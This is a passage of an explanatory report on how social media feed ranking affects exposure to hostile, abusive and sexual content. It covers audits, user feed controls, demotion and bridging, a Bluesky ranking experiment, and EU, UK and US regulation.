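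Between 35 and 56 per cent of the search results were harmful. In ten of the 12 combinations of country and age, that was 1.5 to 7.5 times the share the accounts had seen while scrolling. In France and Sweden, the harmful share had differed by age during scrolling, but those differences evened out in the search results. So whatever causes the age differences in the feed seems to do little to protect a teenager who searches for harmful material. The increase was temporary, which suggests that a few searches don't permanently fill the feed with such videos.

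The absolute levels are less certain. In the Italian feed of the 19-year-old accounts, the model labelled 48.6 per cent of videos as harmful, which is surprisingly high for passive scrolling. The researchers found that the model's labels agreed with those of native speakers at 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These errors affect all the accounts, so comparisons between accounts are more reliable than any single percentage, unless the model makes more mistakes in one language than another.

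Earlier tests often measured how quickly harmful content appeared. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) cites one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which TikTok showed simulated teenagers suicide-related content within 2.6 minutes. This is alarming if the video encourages suicide, but a feed that shows one such video early may show fewer overall than a feed that shows its first after an hour.

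All of these audits combine the effect of the filters with everything else that differs between a teenager's account and an adult's. Kaplan and colleagues' technique for copying accounts could isolate the filters' effect. Researchers could make two copies of one account, turn on the sensitive-content filter for only one, and count the sensitive posts each copy sees over the following weeks. Comparing the counts would measure e in the formula directly.

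### Leaving the ranked feed

Switching to a chronological feed is a blunt way to avoid sensitive posts, and few people do it. Cunningham and colleagues cite research at Twitter in 2022 which found that between 1 and 10 per cent of users had opted out of the ranked feed. European law now requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, though people may not use it.

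The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the effect. If everyone started on the ranked feed and a tenth of views moved to the chronological one, the prevalence of posts hostile to the other political side would fall only from 11.6 to 11.3 per cent. The same move would slightly raise the prevalence of marginal abuse, as measured by Twitter. People who switch may also follow unusually hostile or calm accounts, which would change these estimates.

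Feeds made by other users could have larger effects in either direction. A Bluesky feed might remove all posts about politics or collect only insults. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, note that only a small fraction of people on such platforms build their own feeds, so most of the effect will come from the feeds that other people adopt.

### Telling the feed what you want

Many people find it hard to describe the feed they want. Popowski and colleagues tested whether an interview would help. They asked 400 Americans to choose a kind of feed, such as sports or news, and describe the posts they wanted in it. Half then answered questions from a language model about the feed's purpose, subjects, tone and style. The other half wrote a second description on their own, with a list of things to consider.

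For each description, the system searched up to 20,000 Bluesky posts. A language model discarded irrelevant posts, then scored the rest from 0 to 1 for how well they fit the description. Participants rated the top 20 posts from their first feed and the top 20 from their second, shown in random order.

| | Interview | Second written description |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the new feed | 48% | 33% |
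| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred their first feed | 29% | 28% |

People in the interview group liked 56 per cent of the posts in their new feed, compared with 50 per cent in their first one, and disliked 22 per cent, compared with 28. The written instructions made no significant difference. The interview also strengthened people's preferences between the two feeds, both for and against the new one. Some who preferred their first feed complained that the new one was repetitive. The interview seems to have made people fussier too, since they rated the posts in both feeds lower than the other group did.

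This is evidence about satisfaction only, because the researchers removed adult posts from the collection before anyone saw it and didn't count hostile or abusive posts in the finished feeds. The interviews do suggest that such a tool could make one person's feed gentler and another's ruder. For one person who had asked for unbiased news, the model wrote an instruction that penalised partisan posts and alarmist language. Another person was offered a choice between playful humour, "sharper roasts and mild profanity", and "full-on spicy takes".

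The participants spent about 40 minutes on the study and saw each feed once. Over several weeks, their wishes might change or they might forget to update the description. To deal with this, Barua and colleagues designed Compass, a browser extension for YouTube's short videos. Users list things to "See More" or "Avoid", and the extension occasionally asks them as they scroll whether a video fits the list. It hides videos that match an "Avoid" entry before they appear. To get more of what the user wants, it searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube recommends similar ones.

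In a ten-day trial, eight people used Compass and seven used a simpler version with the same kinds of list but no reminders during scrolling. Videos people had asked to see more of made up 49.3 per cent of what the Compass group watched and 20.3 per cent of what the other group watched. Compass users adjusted their lists an average of 11.5 times each. The other group made one adjustment in total, and one person forgot that the tool existed.

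It is less clear whether Compass reduced the videos people wanted to avoid. Videos that matched an "Avoid" entry made up 6.5 per cent of what Compass users watched and 19 per cent of what the other group watched, but the trial had so few participants that the difference could be due to chance. Both versions filtered these videos, so the trial doesn't show what happens without a filter. Some of the remaining matches were probably false positives, because the researchers used a looser test to count matches than the filters used to hide videos.

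Participants also used "avoid" for whatever they disliked, which was mostly not sensitive content. Of their 154 entries, only 48 were things to avoid. The largest group of these, 11 entries, covered low-quality material such as clickbait-style "ragebait", pranks and AI-generated "slop". Seven more covered politics and conflict, including guns and military videos, but in two entries participants asked to see more of that theme. The participants were mostly aged 18 to 24 and the researchers recruited them through personal connections, so other people's lists might look different. But if most people use such tools to ask for more of what they enjoy, the tools will improve satisfaction much more than they reduce sensitive content.

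Platforms have started to offer simpler tools of this kind. TikTok's "Manage Topics" has sliders for broad subjects such as sport and food. In December 2025 Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", which shows people the topics it has inferred from their behaviour and lets them ask for more or less of each. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see. Meta then adjusts their feed for three days, so someone who wants less hostility permanently would have to keep repeating the request.

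Topic controls also can't target hostility, which can appear in posts on any topic. A user who turned politics down would see fewer angry political posts, but also fewer calm ones, and would still see insults about football or celebrities. With a control that accepts ordinary language, the user could ask for calm political posts, but this would work only if the model can distinguish calm posts from angry ones and the platform gives the request enough weight.

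### Using controls to change other people's feeds

Platforms also learn from controls across many users, for example by training models to predict which posts people will dislike. People can therefore use a control to try to change what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation-based platforms, 32 of whom had deliberately engaged with posts, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds.

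Some of these efforts are organised. Readers on TikTok have encouraged one another to engage with books by authors from marginalised groups, whose work they believe the algorithm suppresses. Fedorova and colleagues built a mathematical model of such campaigns, in which a majority of users like popular items and a minority like niche ones. In the model, a system with too little data learns only the majority's taste and recommends popular items to everyone. If enough of the majority deliberately engage with a niche item, the system learns to recommend it to the minority who want it.

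The boost has to be big enough for the system to detect, but small enough that the system doesn't wrongly classify the helpers as members of the minority and start showing them niche items. Within those limits, the minority gets better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. The company may also gain if it values engagement, because the protest consists of extra engagement. The researchers found a similar benefit when they simulated a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads, but the simulation involved 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked popular books, far more than most real movements could recruit.

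The model concerns content that people want and aren't getting, but coordinated users could promote hostile posts or suppress civil ones in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people see a politician's post and 20 of them press "not interested" because it bores them. If another 50 viewers, all opponents of the politician, agree to press the button too, the rate rises from 2 to 7 per cent, and a system that takes this figure at face value will show the post to fewer people, even if it isn't sensitive.

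Platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they defend against this by capping the influence of such signals, or by giving users trust scores that help decide whether a report lowers a post's ranking immediately or goes to a human reviewer. Facebook also found that negative reactions from a diverse range of people were a good guide to which accounts posted low-quality content. Requiring diversity makes it harder for one political group to bury its opponents' posts, but it also weakens the signal when the people who object to a post have a lot in common, as they often will if the post attacks a minority.

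## What else reduces sensitive content, and who should decide?

A platform that wants less hostility or nudity in its feeds can reduce it regardless of what users say about those posts. It can demote certain types of post, favour posts that people on opposing sides both approve of, or limit the reach of a few very active accounts. Someone then has to decide which posts to demote, whose approval counts and how much posting is too much, and many users may disagree with those decisions.

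### Demoting a type of post

A platform demotes hostile posts by using a classifier to estimate how likely each post is to be hostile and giving that estimate a negative weight. Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 plan for borderline posts followed the same logic. According to Arcamona and colleagues, Instagram goes further and won't recommend some material, such as sensationalist or misleading posts, however much engagement it gets. An account's followers can still see what it posts.

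Facebook used demotion as an emergency measure after the 2020 US election, when it temporarily changed its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* found that these changes reduced misinformation. They also make it harder to interpret the experiment that compared Facebook's ranked and chronological feeds that autumn. The ranked feed contained fewer posts from untrustworthy sources, but the temporary changes may account for some of that difference.

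Demoting sensitive content probably makes people use a platform somewhat less. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, a Stanford-led team used a browser extension and a language model to find hostile political posts in the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans and change the posts' position. Moving these posts down made people feel slightly less hostile to the other party, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*. Those people also spent a little less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Participants knew that the extension would alter their feeds but not in which direction, so their expectations are unlikely to explain the results.

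Classifiers also make mistakes, which matter more when the posts they are meant to detect are rare. Suppose six posts in every 100 are toxic, and a classifier catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag 4.8 toxic posts and 4.7 harmless ones, so about half of the posts the platform demotes will be harmless.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

A platform can reduce partisan hostility without a hostility classifier by looking at who approves of each post, an approach known as bridging. Sparkable, a small non-profit network, gives more visibility to posts rated highly by users who have disagreed about other topics, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute.

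A simple version divides users into two groups and multiplies the groups' approval rates, so a post needs support from both to score well. The table uses invented figures for four posts and two equally sized groups.

| Post | Approval, group A | Approval, group B | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at group B's voters | 80% | 10% | 45% | 0.08 |
| Explanation of a tax proposal | 45% | 40% | 42.5% | 0.18 |
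| Nude photograph, posted by its subject | 55% | 50% | 52.5% | 0.28 |
| Cruel joke about a named schoolteacher | 60% | 55% | 57.5% | 0.33 |

Bridging reduces only the kinds of sensitive content that split the groups it compares. The insult ranks third by average approval, ahead of the tax explanation, but last by the product. The nude photograph and the cruel joke stay at the top in both rankings because opinions of them don't divide along party lines.

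A platform can combine bridging with demotion to deal with a post like the joke. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, tested bridging with and without demotion. Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* explains that one of its five feeds promoted posts with support from both parties, while another did the same and also demoted toxic posts. All five feeds reduced affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one, so the benefit wasn't specific to bridging.

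Companies also use the word "bridging" for something different. The video site Dailymotion adds videos that express a strong or different opinion on a subject the viewer has enjoyed. This shows people more disagreement, but it doesn't require approval from both sides, so an entertaining insult could still do well.

### The Bluesky experiment

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of limits on very active posters, which took place on Bluesky. The researchers recruited 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each one to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election.

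One group got a reverse-chronological feed. The second got an engagement-ranked feed, which took the most popular posts of the past day and week and chose those most similar to posts the person had already engaged with. The third got a redesigned version that the researchers called "diversified extremity". It started from the same kind of ranking, but for posts about politics and social issues, it lowered the scores of toxic posts and raised the scores of constructive ones, meaning those that made specific or well-reasoned points without disrespect. It also lowered the scores of people who posted more than five times in 24 hours, which affected roughly the most active 1 per cent. The count restarted each day.

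In a pilot, the researchers used this formula, without the limit on active posters:

score = ln(likes) × (0.965t + 1.02c) / (t + c)

Here t is the estimated chance that a post is toxic, c is the chance that it is constructive, and ln is the natural logarithm. A post with 1,000 likes starts with a score of 6.91. If it is certainly toxic and not constructive, its score falls to 6.67, the same as an unadjusted post with about 785 likes. If it is certainly constructive and not toxic, its score rises to 7.05, equivalent to about 1,150 likes. The adjustments are small, but the toxic share of the top 250 posts fell from 4.3 to 2.8 per cent. That is only about four posts, so the pilot mainly shows that the formula worked as intended.

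The researchers collected about 20 million posts for the full experiment. Nearly a quarter of Bluesky posts were political and 6 per cent were toxic, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). The researchers filtered out spam, hate speech and sexual material before ranking the posts, so the results apply to ordinary rudeness and outrage but not to nudity.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that, compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content the most, by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. Kellogg Insight puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3 per cent, so the higher figure probably describes outrage. The engagement feed also contained more toxic political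 posts. The redesigned feed consistently had less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, though Northwestern doesn't say how much less.

Much of the toxic content in the feeds came from accounts people didn't follow. When toxicity peaked, 15.8 per cent of the posts shown from those accounts were toxic, compared with 10 per cent from accounts people followed. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts, so most participants saw them because other people had made them popular.

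The redesigned feed contained slightly less constructive content than the engagement feed, although its formula promoted constructive posts. Brady and colleagues found two reasons. About a tenth of constructive posts also expressed outrage, which the engagement feed amplified, and the most active posters wrote more constructive posts and more toxic ones. A limit on frequent posting therefore demotes some thoughtful commentators and would also affect a news agency that publishes all day.

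### What Bluesky users noticed

Participants on the engagement feed came to think their own political side disliked the other side more, especially after the election. Their impressions of toxicity were less predictable. The table gives the differences in their weekly survey answers and logins, before and after the election. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| Measure | Engagement feed compared with chronological | Redesigned feed compared with engagement |
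|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of Bluesky posts that are toxic (0 to 100) | −3.8 before, −1.3* after | +1.5* before, +0.8* after |
| How acceptable others find toxic posts (−50 to 50) | −5.2 before, −4.8 after | +3.4 before, +3.1* after |
| Logins per week | −0.8* before, +0.6* after | +0.2* before, −0.5* after |

People on the engagement feed saw more toxic posts but gave lower estimates of how common they were before the election. Everyone's estimates were about 30 points too high. The engagement group also underestimated others' tolerance of toxic posts. Brady suggests that people saw toxic posts alongside angry replies and concluded that the community disapproved. Northwestern quotes him describing the opposite error, but the survey figures support Kellogg Insight's account.

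After the election, people with the redesigned feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. Northwestern does not report the size of this difference. The questions were about Bluesky as a whole, such as whether people looked forward to using it, so they measure user-level satisfaction. Participants' own political attitudes did not become more or less extreme with any of the feeds.

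The experiment was a poor test of Kellogg Insight's claim that the redesigned feed didn't drive people away. The researchers had told participants to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so equal numbers of logins may show only that people followed the instructions. Of those who used the feeds at all, 17 per cent of the redesigned group dropped out of the study, compared with 20 per cent of the engagement group and 22 per cent of the chronological group, but chance could explain those differences.

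Brady also told Kellogg Insight that the team wasn't making any "top-down decision about content itself", only reducing the influence of extreme users. But the formula penalised toxic posts directly, whoever wrote them. Because one group received all the changes together, we can't tell from the experiment how much of the reduction came from limiting active posters and how much from demoting toxic posts. That matters to a company that wants to avoid judging content, since limiting active posters might have done little by itself.

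The toxicity score also penalised some posts that few people would call hostile. The researchers used Perspective, a Google classifier. One of their examples of a post it labelled toxic is a delighted message, full of swearing, about someone fixing the controls of a graphics program.

### How do these effects compare with those of surveys?

The Bluesky figures look much larger than the reductions of 0.34 to 12 per cent that companies got from survey signals and predicted dislikes. If the engagement feed had 37 per cent more of some material than the chronological feed, switching to the chronological feed would cut that material by 27 per cent, and if it had 80 per cent more, the cut would be 44 per cent. But switching feeds replaces the whole ranking, while the companies added one term to a ranking that already had many. The Bluesky engagement feed also had no quality terms beyond the initial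 filters, so it had more room for improvement than Facebook's would have.

The measures also differ. Brady and colleagues used classifiers to count outraged and toxic posts, whereas Meta counted reports and rule violations, so one set of figures can't be converted into the other.

The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues allows a fairer comparison because it applied both methods to the same posts. Ranking by users' answers cut hostile posts by about a fifth, and adding a penalty for hostility cut the remainder by about two fifths. The penalty used readers' own labels, and a classifier would do less well, but this is still good evidence that penalizing hostile posts directly reduces them more than ranking by what people say they want to see.

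### The case for letting adults decide

Even if demoting posts reduces sensitive content, that doesn't settle whether a platform should demote posts its users want. Arcamona and colleagues write that "users know best what they want to see". An adult who enjoys crude jokes can judge better than a company whether to see them, and most of what people read affects them more than anyone else.

This argument is most convincing when users understand what the ranking does and have a real alternative. AT Protocol's *MySky* describes a Bluesky feed with a settings panel that shows the whole ranking process. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that the feed considers how constructive a post seems, and that more than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August 2026. These people chose a feed that judges content, so direct methods needn't override users'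 wishes. But they are a small minority on Bluesky, which already had more than 5 million registered users in early 2024.

Users also have reason to distrust a platform's judgement. A company that depends on advertising may demote a frank post about breast cancer or a war photograph because it makes advertisers nervous. A company that can demote "divisive" politics could also use that power against a party it dislikes, and outsiders would struggle to tell. Users who set their own filters don't have to trust the company's motives, but they still have to trust it to apply the filters.

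### Why users' preferences may not be enough

Posts can harm people other than those who read them. Arcamona and colleagues name creators, governments, users, advertisers and the company itself as the groups with a stake in Instagram's ranking. The subject of an abusive post who has no account belongs to none of these groups, so no survey or setting on Instagram would record their objection.

Minors are a separate problem because they may be less able to judge what will harm them, and a teenager's wish to see something is a weak reason for a company to supply it. Ranking also influences what people produce. If a platform rewards insults with a large audience, writers who would rather be civil have a reason to be insulting, and readers who never wanted insults will find fewer alternatives.

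An engagement-ranked feed also doesn't simply give each person what they want. In the Bluesky experiment, a small number of people made toxic posts popular, and most participants saw those posts. A platform that stopped recommending such posts to everyone else would follow the majority's behaviour more closely.

### Nudity, abuse and insults

The strength of the two arguments varies across the three sensitive posts in the bridging table. With consensual nudity, the person in the photograph has agreed to its publication and an adult viewer wants to see it. The people most likely to object are those who come across it unwillingly and parents of children who might see it. A filter that is on by default, with a reliable age check for anyone turning it off, protects both groups while leaving other adults the choice.

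Viewers' approval of a nude photograph doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to its being posted. If they didn't, the post is abuse of an identifiable person, however many people enjoy it. A platform therefore needs a separate process to deal with consent before it lets users' preferences decide how widely it shows nudity. Pressure on creators is a smaller concern. If revealing photographs reach far more people, a fitness instructor may feel obliged to post them. A platform could reduce that pressure by giving such photographs no advantage in recommendations.

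Preferences are least useful against abuse of a named person. The schoolteacher in the table can mute every post that mentions them, but their pupils and colleagues will still see the joke. Each additional viewer makes the situation worse for the teacher, even if that viewer enjoys the joke.

The target's wishes can't settle the matter either. A minister accused of corruption may be just as distressed as the teacher, and if distress were enough, powerful people could bury accurate reporting. Neither the audience nor the target can fairly distinguish abuse from criticism, so someone else has to do it, using public rules and offering an appeal. A company's moderators could take on this job, though they may do it badly.

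Partisan insults are a harder case than either, because they have no single victim and the harm from each view is probably tiny. Many readers enjoy them, and people have the most reason to fear a company's bias on political speech. Users' survey answers hardly help, since ranking by them in the Twitter audit left attacks on the reader's political opponents about as common as before.

Bridging has some appeal because it takes both sides into account and the company doesn't have to decide what counts as an insult. But it can push justified criticism down the feed. A post documenting discrimination against a minority might get 90 per cent approval from that minority and 15 per cent from everyone else. Multiplying the two gives a score of about 0.14, which would rank the post below the tax explanation, however accurate the post was.

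A reasonable compromise is to let people see insults from accounts they follow, but not to recommend those posts to anyone else. This respects readers' choices about whom to follow and limits the reward for writing insults. It would also target posts from accounts people don't follow, where the Bluesky researchers found the most toxicity. The platform would still need a classifier and would make mistakes, but a post wrongly classified as an insult would reach fewer new readers while remaining visible to the author's followers.

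### What the law requires

Legislators have used rules that give people or their parents a say in how feeds are ranked, as well as rules that require companies to reduce harmful material or the risks it creates.

| Law | Main requirement for feeds | Choice or exposure |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Platforms must explain the main factors in their recommendations and any options for changing them | Choice |
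| EU Digital Services Act, Article 38 | The largest platforms must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user | Choice |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | The largest platforms must assess and reduce serious risks, if necessary by changing their recommendations | Exposure |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 28 | Platforms open to minors must protect their privacy, safety and security | Mainly exposure |
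| UK Online Safety Act, children's codes (2025) | Riskier services should keep material such as pornography and suicide content out of children's recommendations, and give bullying and violent content less prominence | Mainly exposure |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act (2024) | Platforms may not give under-18s a personalised "addictive feed" without a parent's consent | Choice, by parents |

The rules on choice may not reduce sensitive content. A company can comply with Article 38 by offering a chronological feed, and on Twitter marginally abusive posts were slightly more common in the chronological feed than in the ranked one. The New York law is similarly limited because it restricts how a platform selects posts for teenagers, not what they contain. If teenagers spend less time on a less personalised feed, they may still see less harmful material in total.

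Articles 34 and 35 cover more, but they largely let the company choose how to comply. The risks they cover include illegal content and harm to elections, public debate, minors and mental well-being. Abuse of a named person may itself be illegal. Partisan insults are mostly lawful, so a platform would have to address them as a wider risk to public debate. Lawful nudity between adults is not a listed risk, although children's access to it is covered.

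The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on Article 28 of the Digital Services Act recommend that platforms give minors' explicit feedback priority over their behaviour when choosing what to show them. But a teenager with an eating disorder may explicitly ask for diet videos, so the guidelines also recommend that platforms prevent minors from repeatedly seeing content that could harm them.

American governments have less freedom to regulate what adults see. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it arranges posts according to its own content standards. The Court did not decide whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A company that demotes insults because it disapproves of them may therefore have stronger constitutional protection than one that ranks purely by clicks.

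The most recent American changes for minors came from negotiation. DiResta and Kramer (2026) report in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that Meta agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced almost all the state attorneys general. Meta had said for years that making its apps much safer would break them, so the agreement suggests its feeds were easier to change than it had claimed.

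Some researchers think companies won't change feeds for adults without similar pressure. Burton and colleagues tested alternative ways of selecting posts in an experiment on political and social topics and found that simple changes affected what people came to believe. Platforms may avoid such changes if making them threatens their business, so political regulation may be necessary, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*.

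### Measuring long-term value

The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes regulating how companies evaluate their feeds rather than which posts the feeds show. It wants platforms to explain their designs, give users meaningful choices with default settings that protect them, and publish audited assessments of their algorithms' long-term effects.

The main tool would be a long-term holdout, a group of users who don't receive new features for at least 12 months. If a platform stops sending annoying notifications, for example, people may use the app less in the first month, but more of them may still be using it a year later. Holdouts are harder for small services, which need most of their users to test new features.

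Companies can't wait a year before every decision, so they also need early measures that predict long-term value. The best ones closely track whether people get what they use the service for. The dating app Hinge asks users whether they met a match in person and how the date went, which is a better measure of the app's usefulness than the number of profiles they viewed. Such a measure is harder to choose for a general social network, where one person wants news and another wants to keep up with relatives.

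The Institute also recommends splitting the data from each experiment. If a company tests 100 ranking changes that have no effect, each measured with a standard error of 0.1 per cent, the one with the best result will appear to raise retention by about 0.25 per cent. If the company uses half of the data to choose a change and the other half to measure its effect, this false gain will usually disappear, although each estimate will be less precise.

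Better measurement may make little difference if employees earn bonuses and promotions for increasing engagement. The Institute thinks new kinds of feed are more likely to come from services that don't depend on conventional advertising, such as subscription services. But people will also pay for a feed that insults their opponents.

Auditors should therefore measure more than long-term value to users. They should also report how much sensitive content people see, by type and age group, and ask people whether they have been the target of abuse. Ordinary holdouts miss the ranking's effects on what people write. To measure those effects, a company could change the ranking for whole communities or countries and compare them with others where it stayed the same.
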